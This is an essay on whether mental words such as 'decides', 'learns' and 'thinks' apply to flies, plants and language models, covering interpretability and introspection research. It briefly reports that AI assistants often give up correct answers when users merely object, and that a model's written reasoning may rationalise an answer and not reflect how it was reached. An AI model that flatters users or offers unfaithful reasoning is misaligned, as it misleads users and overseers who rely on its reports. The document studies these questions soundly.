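Weak evidence makes her slower and less accurate. If she demands twice as much evidence, she makes far fewer mistakes but takes more than twice as long.

People behave much like this in such tasks, giving mostly quick answers and a few very slow ones. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues note in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that the model reproduces this pattern. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early versions predicted that right and wrong answers would take equally long, which is rarely true. Ratcliff solved this by letting the drift rate vary from one trial to the next. Psychologists now use the model for choices that depend on perception, memory or preference. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) explain in *The Diffusion Decision Model* how it separates accuracy and response times into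 different parts of the process, so that researchers can tell whether someone is slow because the evidence is poor or because she is cautious.

Fruit flies also fit the model. In *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila*, DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck tested flies that had learned to tell two strengths of an odour apart. The closer the two strengths were, the longer the flies took and the more mistakes they made, in the proportions the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer still, especially over difficult choices.

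### From a shared equation to a shared sense

In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor turns this into a version of a familiar argument about other minds. My choices come from decision-making, and a model of decision-making fits them. The same model fits other people's choices. Either they make decisions too, or something else explains the same pattern. The first explanation is simpler, so other people probably make decisions. She argues that anyone who accepts this about other people should accept it about flies.

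But very different things can share an equation. A weight bouncing on a spring obeys the same equation as the current in a circuit with a coil, a capacitor and a resistor. The coil corresponds to the weight's mass, the resistor to friction, and the charge on the capacitor to how far the spring has stretched. Both systems literally oscillate and gradually settle down, but nothing in the circuit stretches and the spring has no voltage. The shared equation justifies using the same words for the pattern it describes, but not for the physical quantities its symbols stand for.

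"Decides" could be either kind of word. When a gentle current carries a grain of pollen along a narrow channel and water molecules knock it about at random, the grain's position obeys the drift-diffusion equation, with the ends of the channel as the boundaries. In a weaker current, the grain takes longer to get out and more often leaves by the upstream end, just as the woman is slower and makes more mistakes when the evidence is weak. But the grain doesn't decide anything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that physicists, financial analysts and cosmologists all use the same mathematics.

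Figdor can answer that a model, in her account, includes both an equation and an interpretation of what its symbols stand for. In the woman's case *x* stands for evidence, but the position of the pollen isn't evidence of anything. This is a good reply, but it means that a close fit can't by itself show that a fly makes decisions. We also need a reason to believe that something in the fly is evidence.

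A further problem is that, even in humans, the same data can fit two different accounts of what happens between stimulus and choice. *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* (Gamboa, 2023) describes a rival model in which the brain predicts what each possible stimulus would look like, compares the predictions with what it receives, and calculates how probable each stimulus is. Under certain assumptions, researchers can translate either model into the other, so both predict the same choices and response times. Gamboa concludes that a good fit alone is not strong evidence for any particular mental process, let alone one that people share with flies.

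Researchers have studied how flies accumulate evidence in the brain, as well as fitting models to their choices. Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, traced the process to about 160 of the 100,000 neurons in a fly's brain. While the fly smells the odours, the voltage in these cells rises towards the level at which they fire, over about the time the fly takes to choose. Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023), in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, then used light to add tiny pulses of voltage to these cells while flies were choosing. The flies chose sooner and were only slightly less accurate, as expected if each pulse counted as a little extra evidence. The results also fitted the idea that flies keep a running total better than the idea that they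 wait for one very strong sample.

These experiments answer much of Gamboa's objection. The voltage depends on the odours and affects where the fly goes, and the fly has learned to avoid one of the odours. That seems enough to call the voltage evidence, at least in the sense in which the woman's brain collects evidence about dots.

García Rodríguez objects instead that we can use the model to learn *how* flies decide only if we already accept that they are capable of deciding. He quotes Figdor's remark that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". He suggests that mental words cover a family of features, such as flexible behaviour, feelings and fitting a mathematical model, and that a word can apply to something that has only some of them. That would let scientists speak literally about neurons without finding anything that all thinkers share. But if one feature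 is enough, the pollen qualifies because it fits a model. Without some limit on which features count, the proposal will have the problem of the word that is true of everything.

Perhaps "decides" has the same sense for flies and for people, but only for one kind of human decision. Psychologists fitted the model to quick choices about dots and odours, not to decisions like whether to leave a job. Someone deciding whether to leave a job can give reasons, ask a friend for advice and later change their mind. Someone who presses a key within a second does none of this, and neither does a fly. The model therefore supports "the fly decided which smell was stronger", but hardly supports the headline of the University of Oxford's *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014). We wouldn't normally say that someone thought before pressing the key, unless we meant only that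 they waited until they were sure.

The evidence is weaker for single neurons. Gamboa describes cells in a monkey's midbrain that respond strongly to an unexpected reward, such as juice. Once the monkey has learned that a signal comes before the reward, the cells respond to the signal instead, and they go quiet if the reward doesn't arrive. A model of animal learning fits this activity well, and Figdor concludes that groups of neurons learn to predict rewards much as monkeys do. She thinks the same verb can describe a whole and its parts, since a planet and the atomic nuclei inside it both rotate. That is true of "rotates" but not of "acquits", since a jury acquits a defendant without any juror acquitting him. The monkey's expectation makes it look towards the juice and lick its lips. The cells contribute to this behaviour, but they have no reward of their own to expect.

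### Learning without a brain

A growing group of biologists and philosophers believe that cognition began long before brains did, and they call its simplest forms *basal cognition*. In *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) defines cognition as the process by which an organism acquires, stores, transforms and uses information to regulate its behaviour. By this definition, all living things have cognition. Bacteria, for example, release chemicals and detect how much has built up, which lets a colony change its behaviour once it has enough members.

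The strongest reason for using mental words here is that these cells and organisms do more than react to what is happening now. In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University found that human cells from outside the nervous system respond more strongly to several short chemical pulses with gaps between them than to one long pulse. Students similarly learn more from several short lessons than from one long one. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues in Japan exposed a slime mould, which has no neurons, to spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals. It crawled more slowly during each spell. When the next spell was due, it often slowed again even though the air had not changed.

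In 2009, physicists reproduced the slime mould's apparent anticipation of the cold with a circuit of four components, including a memristor, whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. The circuit is similar to the one that behaves like a spring, and after a few regular pulses it keeps oscillating at roughly the same rate. This can be explained without the word "anticipates". When a reader raised memristors with Figdor, she replied that she had confined her claims to living things. But her argument from shared models gives her no reason to exclude nonliving things, and she expects that advances in artificial intelligence may remove the restriction.

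Dodig-Crnkovic says that materials that adapt to their surroundings have at most "proto-cognition", because they don't maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. Cold, dry air can harm a slime mould in a way that a missed pulse doesn't harm a circuit. That difference may justify saying that the slime mould protects itself, but it doesn't show that the slime mould has any expectation about the next hour, since a simple internal rhythm could protect it just as well.

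Her framework also shows how a word can change meaning along a scale. She calls all organisms sentient, but says that at the lowest levels this means regulation, not conscious experience. Yet her definition mentions "meaningful experiences of preference". A bacterium swimming away from a poison and a mouse in pain both count as sentient, but if the bacterium experiences nothing, the word means something different in each case. A word can cover different degrees of one quality without changing meaning, as "weight" does, but here the quality itself seems to change somewhere between the bacterium and the mouse.

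The sharpest dispute concerns plants. Mimosas fold their leaves when disturbed. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2014 that the plants stop folding after repeated harmless disturbances but still respond to a new kind, which suggests that they aren't simply exhausted. Psychologists call this pattern habituation and treat it as a simple form of learning. A group of botanists had already complained in 2007 that the new field of plant neurobiology relied on "superficial analogies and questionable extrapolations", a phrase that Gamboa quotes.

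Lincoln Taiz and seven colleagues made the best-known attack on the claim that plants are conscious in their 2019 paper, *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*. They relied on a survey of animals by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who had proposed that consciousness requires a brain of a certain complexity. Only vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses met that standard. Because plants have no neurons, Taiz and his colleagues put the likelihood that they are conscious at "effectively nil".

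Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo answered in 2021 that we shouldn't rule out in advance that plants have evolved an experience of their own, but said they were not offering a positive argument for it. Mallatt joined several of Taiz's group in a further rebuttal that year. The defenders are right that a standard based on animal brains can't prove that nothing else is conscious, just as a robot's lack of neurons couldn't prove that it isn't conscious. But this gives us no reason to believe that plants are conscious, and a tomato plant gives us much less evidence of consciousness than a robot that behaves like a person would.

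Whether plants learn is a separate question that experiments can answer. In 2016, Gagliano's group reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate a breeze from a fan with light, and later grew toward the side where the breeze predicted light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and analysed the results without knowing how each plant had been trained. He did not find the effect. Biologists can disagree about this result while agreeing on what would confirm it, so "learns" keeps its meaning when applied to plants. But even if mimosas do learn, it doesn't follow that they work anything out, since sea slugs also habituate and few people would call that thinking.

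### Names that programmers choose

A programmer can name a procedure "learn" before it has done anything, whereas a biologist who says that a plant learns has at least seen the plant do something. The American computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized such names as "wishful mnemonics" in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what she was supposed to show, and may fool herself before anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether she could convince anyone that it does part of what understanding does.

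One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s that could solve some logical puzzles. He thought the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused much less excitement. With a plain name, evidence of understanding has to come from what the program does, but the name doesn't prove that the program understands nothing.

"Attention" is now the name of a calculation in most language models. When the network processes a word, it gives every earlier word a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information stored for those words. In "The table fell over because it was wobbly", the word "it" might give most of its weight to "table". If we call this calculation G0035, or weighted averaging, it still bears some resemblance to human attention, because giving more weight to one word leaves less for the others.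 But a network takes many such averages at once, while a person listening to one conversation usually loses track of others nearby.

The name "attention" also encouraged a doubtful inference. If a woman's attention was on the price when she chose a coat, the price probably helps to explain her choice. Some researchers similarly treated attention weights as an explanation of a network's answer. They probably wouldn't have done so without checking if the mechanism had been called a weighted average. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different weights could often produce the same answer, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that the weights can still be informative.

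"Inference" is a clearer case of a changed sense. Engineers use it to mean running a network, as opposed to training it, and they could say "running the model" instead without losing any meaning. Even a network with random weights, which outputs gibberish, performs inference in this sense. In the ordinary sense, someone infers a conclusion because something else supports it. A detective who says "I inferred that he was lying" means that he based this conclusion on evidence. A language model may also make inferences in the ordinary sense, but the engineers' use of the word is not evidence that it does.

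"Thinking" is harder to classify. Since late 2024, developers have trained many language models to write a long text before they answer, and companies often show it to users under the heading "thinking". The text may include a first attempt, a remark that it contains a mistake, and a new attempt. Writing this text first often improves the answer. But in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the heading is a harmful metaphor. They prefer "intermediate tokens". Tokens are the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. They fear that when the text looks like careful reasoning, people will trust wrong answers and researchers will look for human habits of thought in it.

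One group of researchers trained small networks to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search program had taken, and the correct path. The trained networks wrote out a similar record before giving a path, and often found the right path after writing an invalid record. The researchers then trained other networks on examples that paired each maze with the record from a different maze. These networks did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So a text can help a network reach the right answer even when its apparent steps don't support that answer.

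This shows that better answers aren't enough to justify the heading, but the steps may still contribute to the answers in the large models that people use. Those models learned from human writing, where each step usually relates to the next, while the small networks were trained only on mazes and records. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish text that rationalises an answer the model would have given anyway from text that carries out a calculation the model needs. When they made a task hard enough to require written steps, the text revealed what the model was doing.

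We also distinguish between people who use their written working to reach an answer and people who add it afterwards. If a student writes out a long multiplication and we change a 7 to a 4 halfway through, she will get a different answer, because she uses what is on the page. If she copied the answer from a neighbour and added the working later, our change makes no difference. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a language model this way in 2023 by inserting mistakes into its written steps. The mistakes often changed the answer on some kinds of question and hardly ever did on others. The same heading on the screen can therefore cover both text that affects the model's answer and text that has little effect on it.

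## Does "thinking" mark a real difference among language models?

Researchers can test whether a model's written steps affect its answers, one model and one kind of question at a time. Some philosophers think such tests are irrelevant because no language model thinks. If they are right, "thinking" can't distinguish one language model from another, though it may still distinguish people from language models.

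People once defended this view by pointing to what models couldn't do. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages between two stranded people and starts answering in place of one of them. This works until the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its replies didn't help either.

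Any widely used chatbot can now give sensible advice about the bear, and the strongest models of late 2026 can solve problems written to challenge professional mathematicians. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then no longer Anthropic's strongest model, had noticed a bug in code it was reading and had recognised what a protein does from its raw sequence. So a denial based on GPT-2's mistakes is out of date. But Bender and Koller's main claim was that text alone can't teach a system what words mean, and good advice about bears doesn't refute that.

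### Evidence about words

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer a different argument, which they contrast with Bender and Koller's:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because nothing can be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain the premises in *How LLMs Might Think*. A rational thinker mostly makes correct inferences, and an inference is correct when its starting beliefs entail or support its final belief.

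The second premise depends on what a model's evidence is about. A person asked whether Lisbon is in Portugal might remember a map. Stoljar and Zhang think that a model has beliefs only about statistical patterns in text, for example that "Lisbon" often occurs near "Portugal". If it concludes from this that the city is in the country, it has confused words with the things they stand for, like someone who concludes that Lisbon is small because "Lisbon" has six letters. If it concludes only that "Portugal" is a likely next word, its inference may be correct but is only about words.

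This last possibility would make the argument's second premise false. A grammarian who works out which word is likely to come next is thinking rationally. A model that made correct inferences about words would therefore be a rational thinker too, if only on that subject. To save the premise, Stoljar and Zhang need "thinks" to mean "thinks about the world".

It is also doubtful that a model's evidence is only about words. A child learns about cups from patterns of light on her retinas, but her beliefs are about cups. Similarly, a model could learn from text about things other than text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. For example, a model predicting the next word of a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics.

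An experiment with the board game Othello supports Goldstein and Levinstein's view that language models have internal representations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of legal moves. They could then tell from its internal state which squares each player held, though the network had never been shown a board. When they altered that state, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This shows that training on sequences of symbols can produce more than a record of which symbols tend to go together. It doesn't prove that the network had beliefs about Othello, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the representations in language models amount to beliefs.

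### Bad reasoning is still reasoning

Stoljar and Zhang offer the first premise as a generalisation, not as true by definition, and they accept that people make many predictable mistakes. They support the premise by arguing that if we can't find a single case in which something responds correctly to its evidence, it is better to suppose that it isn't a thinker than that it is a thinker "in this egregious sense irrational".

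Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if a model is irrational, it thinks, because being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and making an inference, even an incorrect one, is a kind of thinking. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. They argue that the main theories of inference count incorrect inferences as inferences. These include Cameron Buckner's theory, which allows animals to infer by judging that one situation is like another. His example is a group of lions that don't normally hunt giraffes but have learned to attack one that is stuck in a sandy riverbed. If a lioness attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe, she gets kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference.

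They are right about the student and the lioness, but both of these also get things right. If nothing on the student's page had anything to do with the line before it, the teacher might well conclude that the student was scribbling. Stoljar and Zhang can say that this is their point, since something that never responds correctly to its evidence isn't making inferences at all, even bad ones. So the reply shows that a thinker can be irrational some of the time, perhaps most of the time, but not that it can always be irrational. Stoljar and Zhang's argument then works only if models never respond correctly to evidence about the world, and the case for that was weak.

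### Inference and association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they think only by *association*. In an association, one thought brings up another only because the two have occurred together, whereas in an inference it does so because the first supports the second. Someone who concludes that the grass is wet because she believes it rained last night has made an inference, while someone who hears "unscrupulous" and thinks of lawyers has made an association. We would still say that the word made her think of lawyers, so a mind that only made associations would be thinking in one ordinary sense of "thinking".

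They tell the two apart by what can change the transition from one thought to the next. Suppose a man eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish, and gets sick, and from then on the smell makes him feel ill. Telling him that someone had poisoned that plate gives him an excellent reason to stop blaming the fish, but the smell still makes him feel ill. *Extinction* may help, in which he smells the dish repeatedly without getting sick and the link weakens. So may *counterconditioning*, in which the smell comes with something pleasant and takes on the opposite value. By contrast, the woman who inferred that the grass was wet will think again if she learns that someone had covered the lawn.

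On their test, a transition is probably associative if extinction and counterconditioning can change it directly but reasons can't. They consider four ways of changing a trained language model's behavior.

| Intervention | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that always follows "sleep" with "furiously" reads Wikipedia, where the pair is rare, and stops | Extinction |
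| Training on human ratings | People give low scores to "that's a stupid question", and the model stops saying it | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting such as temperature | The model's choice of words becomes more or less predictable | Doesn't act directly on any one transition |
| Chatting | A user gives the model a reason to change its answer | Not a rational intervention |

Temperature is an example of a setting that changes a model's output directly. A model gives each possible next word a score *z*, and chooses a word with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where *T* is the temperature. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model chooses the first 73 per cent of the time when *T* is 1, and 62 per cent of the time when *T* is 2. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities like this for every word the model chooses, so we can't tell from the less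 predictable text whether the model had been thinking.

The first two classifications are less secure than they look, because training can do more than strengthen or weaken associations between things paired in its examples. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to make risky decisions. When later asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the training had linked "risk" with "I". But if an association can form between things that never appeared together in the training examples, it isn't much like the one a dog learns when a bell is repeatedly paired with food.

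### A model that changes its answer

The fourth intervention matters most, because people give models reasons all the time. Suppose a user tells a model that she posted a parcel on Thursday and that delivery takes three working days. The model's first answer is that the parcel will arrive on Sunday. She replies that Saturday and Sunday aren't working days, and the model changes its answer to Tuesday. She never mentioned Tuesday, so the model can't have copied the answer from her, and it seems to have responded to the reason she gave.

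Gottlieb and colleagues accept that models seem to learn during a conversation, and that this doesn't look much like conditioning. But they argue that a reason can only influence someone who believes it, and that a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so on this argument nothing the user says can become a belief, and the user's point about weekends can't be the model's reason for saying Tuesday.

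This seems too strict, because people can respond to a reason without storing it for long. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form most kinds of lasting memory, but he could still hold a conversation. If someone had corrected his sum and he had changed the answer, it would be odd to deny that he had followed the correction just because he soon forgot it. The model's weights don't change during the chat, but its internal activity does, since the network now processes the remark about weekends along with the question. Gottlieb and colleagues also begin by counting both passing judgments and standing beliefs as thoughts, so they can allow for a thought that lasts only as long as the conversation.

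Their view is partly right, however. If another user asks the same question the next day, the model may well answer Sunday again. They hope nothing depends on whether the thinker is the underlying model or one of its many running instances, but here only the instance changed its answer for a reason.

The parcel example also needs a control, since a model might change its answer whenever a user sounds dissatisfied. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user merely questioned them. So we should try other replies on copies of the same conversation. One reply could be only "That's wrong", and another could give a bad reason, such as that the parcel is blue. If the model changes its answer just as readily after these replies, the point about weekends probably didn't cause the change. If it changes its answer only for the good reason,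 and then correctly works out when a parcel posted on Friday will arrive, that is fairly good evidence of inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues consider whether a model might instead respond to reasons by shifting its attention. They object that attention counts as rational only when an inference directs it, so we would first need to know whether the model makes inferences. The comparison between good and bad reasons avoids this circularity because it tests whether the model's answer depends on the reasons given for it, without assuming how that dependence arises.

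A model doesn't need to reflect on its reasons to count as thinking. Melis and Monsó's *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* distinguishes responding to reasons from reflecting on them, and argues that many animals can do the first. A dog that runs to the front door when it hears a car, and then to the back door when it hears a key there, has changed its expectation because of new evidence, without having to consider whether the evidence was good. If we required reflection of language models but not of dogs, "thinks" would no longer mark the same difference in both.

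A very complicated set of associations could perhaps pass all these tests, but it would have to be sensitive to what supports what, which is how we distinguished inference from association. Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association, so on his view, saying that models "only associate" doesn't tell us much until we know how refined their associations are.

### Failures and histories

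*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines *inflationism* as the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are warranted, and *deflationism* as the view that none are. It examines two common ways of arguing for deflationism.

One argument for doubting that a language model reasons is that its performance is fragile. A student who does well in her own tutor's arithmetic tests but guesses in everyone else's has probably memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a small detail, we have less reason to believe that it solved the first version by reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle but think people are too quick to use it.

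One of their examples is that models had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Another example is an old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash, and whose surgeon then says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. They had evidently matched the riddle to the familiar version without reading it properly. People make the same kind of mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

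This comparison shows that one failure isn't enough to deny that something can reason, but the model may still not have been reasoning when it got the riddle wrong. We would say that a person who answers "two" stopped thinking about the question too early. So the failure is evidence about that answer, even if it is weak evidence about what the model can do on other occasions.

The other deflationist strategy appeals to how a model came to behave as it does, or to the mechanism that produces its answers. On this view, a model "just predicts the next word", so we don't need to mention thoughts to explain what it says. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that two explanations can both be true. Explaining a woman's departure by the activity of her nerve cells doesn't rule out that she left because she was bored. Predicting the next word also covers many different tasks. To complete "All men are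 mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to find the conclusion of an argument. It might do so by reasoning or by remembering the example, and "predicts the next word" describes both.

They also complain that "it predicts the next word" can explain anything a model has already done but predicts almost nothing about what it will do next. If we say that a model can work out what other people believe, we expect it to handle new stories about people who are mistaken, which we can test. When such predictions come true, we have a good reason to prefer the mental explanation.

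They accept an important exception. Models learned from text in which people describe their experiences, so they would probably produce such descriptions whether or not they had any experiences. Likewise, a model that has read millions of opinions about capital punishment would probably write "I think capital punishment is wrong" whether or not it held that opinion. But reading many solutions doesn't by itself supply the answer to a new problem. So training history is a strong reason not to take a model's word for its opinions, but a much weaker reason to deny that it worked something out.

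### Modest inflationism and its rivals

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They think people's readiness to treat chatbots as having minds is a reason to attribute a mental state to them, unless something defeats that reason, provided the state doesn't require too much. They think beliefs, desires and knowledge may qualify, but they are much more cautious about conscious experience, which requires more.

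Grzankowski and colleagues rely on theories that require fairly little for belief. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, for example, to believe that the shop is shut is to have an internal state that represents the shop as shut and has the usual effects of such a belief. They admit that such an account may leave out much of what human belief involves. They suggest calling the simpler state "F-belief" and argue that a model with F-beliefs has something genuinely mental, even if it lacks full human beliefs.

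Here "believes" may be changing its meaning. If people and dogs also have F-beliefs, along with much else, then the word can refer to something they share with a model. But if researchers adjust the definition of F-belief until models satisfy it, they have only introduced a technical term. Which of these is the case depends on what counts as "the usual effects". A woman who believes that the shop is shut won't set out for it. A model that says the shop is shut and recommends going there in the next sentence has written a sentence without having even a simpler kind of belief.

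Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. Grzankowski and colleagues note that they are unusual in defending inflationism about mental states in general, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from ordinary descriptions of what a chatbot does, such as that it answered a question, and argue from these to the rest of a mind. They argue that answering a question requires understanding it, that a good answer shows knowledge, and that knowledge requires belief. They call the usual objection a "game of lacks", in which a critic names something that models supposedly don't have, such as a body or contact with the world. They reply that models do have it, or that some people think without it.

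The reply often works against a single item on the list, but Cappelen and Dever's starting point may assume more than it seems to. The conversing lookup table also gives good answers, and nobody should conclude from this that it knows anything. If "answered" just means "produced a suitable reply", it doesn't imply understanding. If it does imply understanding, a critic can deny that chatbots answer questions. Cappelen and Dever can say that ordinary descriptions are evidence, and that we stop applying them to the lookup table because we know how it works, but then we also need to know how a chatbot works to tell whether they apply to it.

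*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a deflationist argument that better test scores can't refute. It holds that a model's words would need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that a model can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. A parrot can say "Land ahoy" in a kitchen without saying anything about land. If models are like this, their written steps aren't premises and conclusions, and a reader who finds an argument in them has supplied it herself.

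They consider the reply that deference to other speakers is enough. A man who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms when he says "elm", because he uses the word as other people do. But he intends to use it that way, and they would ask what in a model corresponds to his intention. The question is reasonable, but it counts against thinking only if models lack intentions, and someone who believes that models think will want a separate argument for that. It also concerns what a model's words mean, and a system could work something out even if its outputs meant nothing. The Othello network's moves aren't sentences, but they depend on something that represents the board.

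### Can a model detect its own states?

All these arguments are about what goes on inside a model. Researchers can study this by recording the model's *activations*, the numbers that its parts pass to one another as it processes a text, and by changing those numbers to see what happens. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used this method to test whether models can report their own internal states.

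To find an activation pattern associated with a concept such as dust, he prompted a model with "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials he added the pattern for one of 50 randomly chosen words, and in others he added nothing. The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and named the right concept. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have identified the concept by reading its own answer.

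With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. That rate is low, but a guesser would almost never name the right word. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the model never claimed to notice anything. The injections might have made it more likely to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey also tried them with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections did not make it answer yes more often.

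Some failures are odd. After researchers injected the concept "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the reply even though the model reported not detecting it. People can also miss what influences them. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality.

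In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it said that the word was an accident. When he injected the pattern for bread into its activations *before* the word appeared, it more often claimed to have meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect. So the model was using a record of its own earlier state, not only rereading the conversation to decide whether "bread" was a likely answer.

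He also told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums was often present even when he told them not to think about aquariums, but it was stronger when he told them to. In Opus 4.1, it faded before the last stage of processing and had essentially no effect on the words the model wrote, which is at least a little like having a thought and keeping it to oneself.

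Lindsey cautions that models never encounter injected patterns in ordinary use and that he used only a few different prompts. He suggests that a fairly simple mechanism for detecting unusual activity might explain the successes, without anything like a general ability to look inward. The experiment also can't confirm the model's descriptions of a thought as feeling "intrusive" or "sudden". A creature can think without being able to report its thoughts, as dogs and babies presumably do. These tests therefore measure an ability that few thinkers need, and a model that fails them may still think.

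### Words that a model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something closer to thinking itself. They started from a theory that most activity in the human brain goes on automatically and separately, but a small part enters a *global workspace*. Many other processes can use the workspace's contents, so a person can describe them, keep them in mind and reason with them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a deliberate plan about where to go shopping as an example of these contents, in contrast to the processing that controls your posture while you read.

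To look for a workspace in a language model, they developed a technique called the Jacobian lens. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it has an internal state *h*, which is a long list of numbers. Suppose we change one of these numbers very slightly at a middle layer. This will change the final state, *h*_final, and make some words more likely and others less likely, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects at every position in a thousand texts and averaged them:

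J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Multiplying the state *h* by J estimates the final state that *h* tends to lead to. The model's usual last step then turns this estimate into a ranking of words. The top words are those that the state predisposes the model to output, whether or not it ever does. The averaging separates a general tendency to mention something from how the model uses it in one particular text.

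In one demonstration, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but as it did so, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. The lens also showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

They then tested whether these internal words had the other features of a workspace. They report that a model can call up the words on request, reason with them and use them for many tasks, and that the words make up only a small part of its activity. When they suppressed the words, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down.

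This result is promising for the idea that "thinking" marks a real difference, because it resembles the difference between working out a route and following the signs by habit. If a model also has some processing that it can report and reason with, and much more that runs automatically, "thinking about it" could distinguish one of the model's states from another based on a difference inside the model rather than on how impressed the user was.

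The resemblance has limits, several of which Gurnee and colleagues point out. According to the theory, separate processes in the brain compete to enter the workspace, and signals travel back and forth between regions. A language model has no obviously separate processes of this kind, and it shares information in a single pass through its layers, in one direction. The lens is also approximate. It finds concepts that match a single chunk of text, so it can miss those that need several, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

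The researchers also work for Anthropic, which makes the model. The company invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed while they were discussing it with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. The discussion probably improved the report, but it isn't a replication. Other researchers can look for the same patterns in models that anyone can download, and lens results for some of these models are already public.

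### Telling two models apart

If two models both solve a puzzle, changing its details can help show which of them worked out the answer and which remembered it. Looking inside the models can help too.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, including Lindsey and Gurnee, asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that a representation of Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the question didn't mention Texas. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply memorised "Austin" as the answer to that question, this replacement should not have changed its answer.

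Texas is associated with Houston, cowboys and oil as well as Austin, so something made the model choose the capital. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that Dallas reminded the model of Texas, and Texas reminded it of Austin, but that would not explain the choice. A harder test would use facts that nobody has ever put together. Suppose two stories say that Mira lives on Green Street. In one, everyone on the street has a red door, and in the other, no one does. Both stories link Mira, the street and red doors, so a system that relied only on which words go together should say much the same about her door in both, while a system that makes inferences should give opposite answers. If researchers could also find the step about Green Street inside the model, and change the answer by changing the street, it would be hard to say what more the model would have to do to count as working out the answer.

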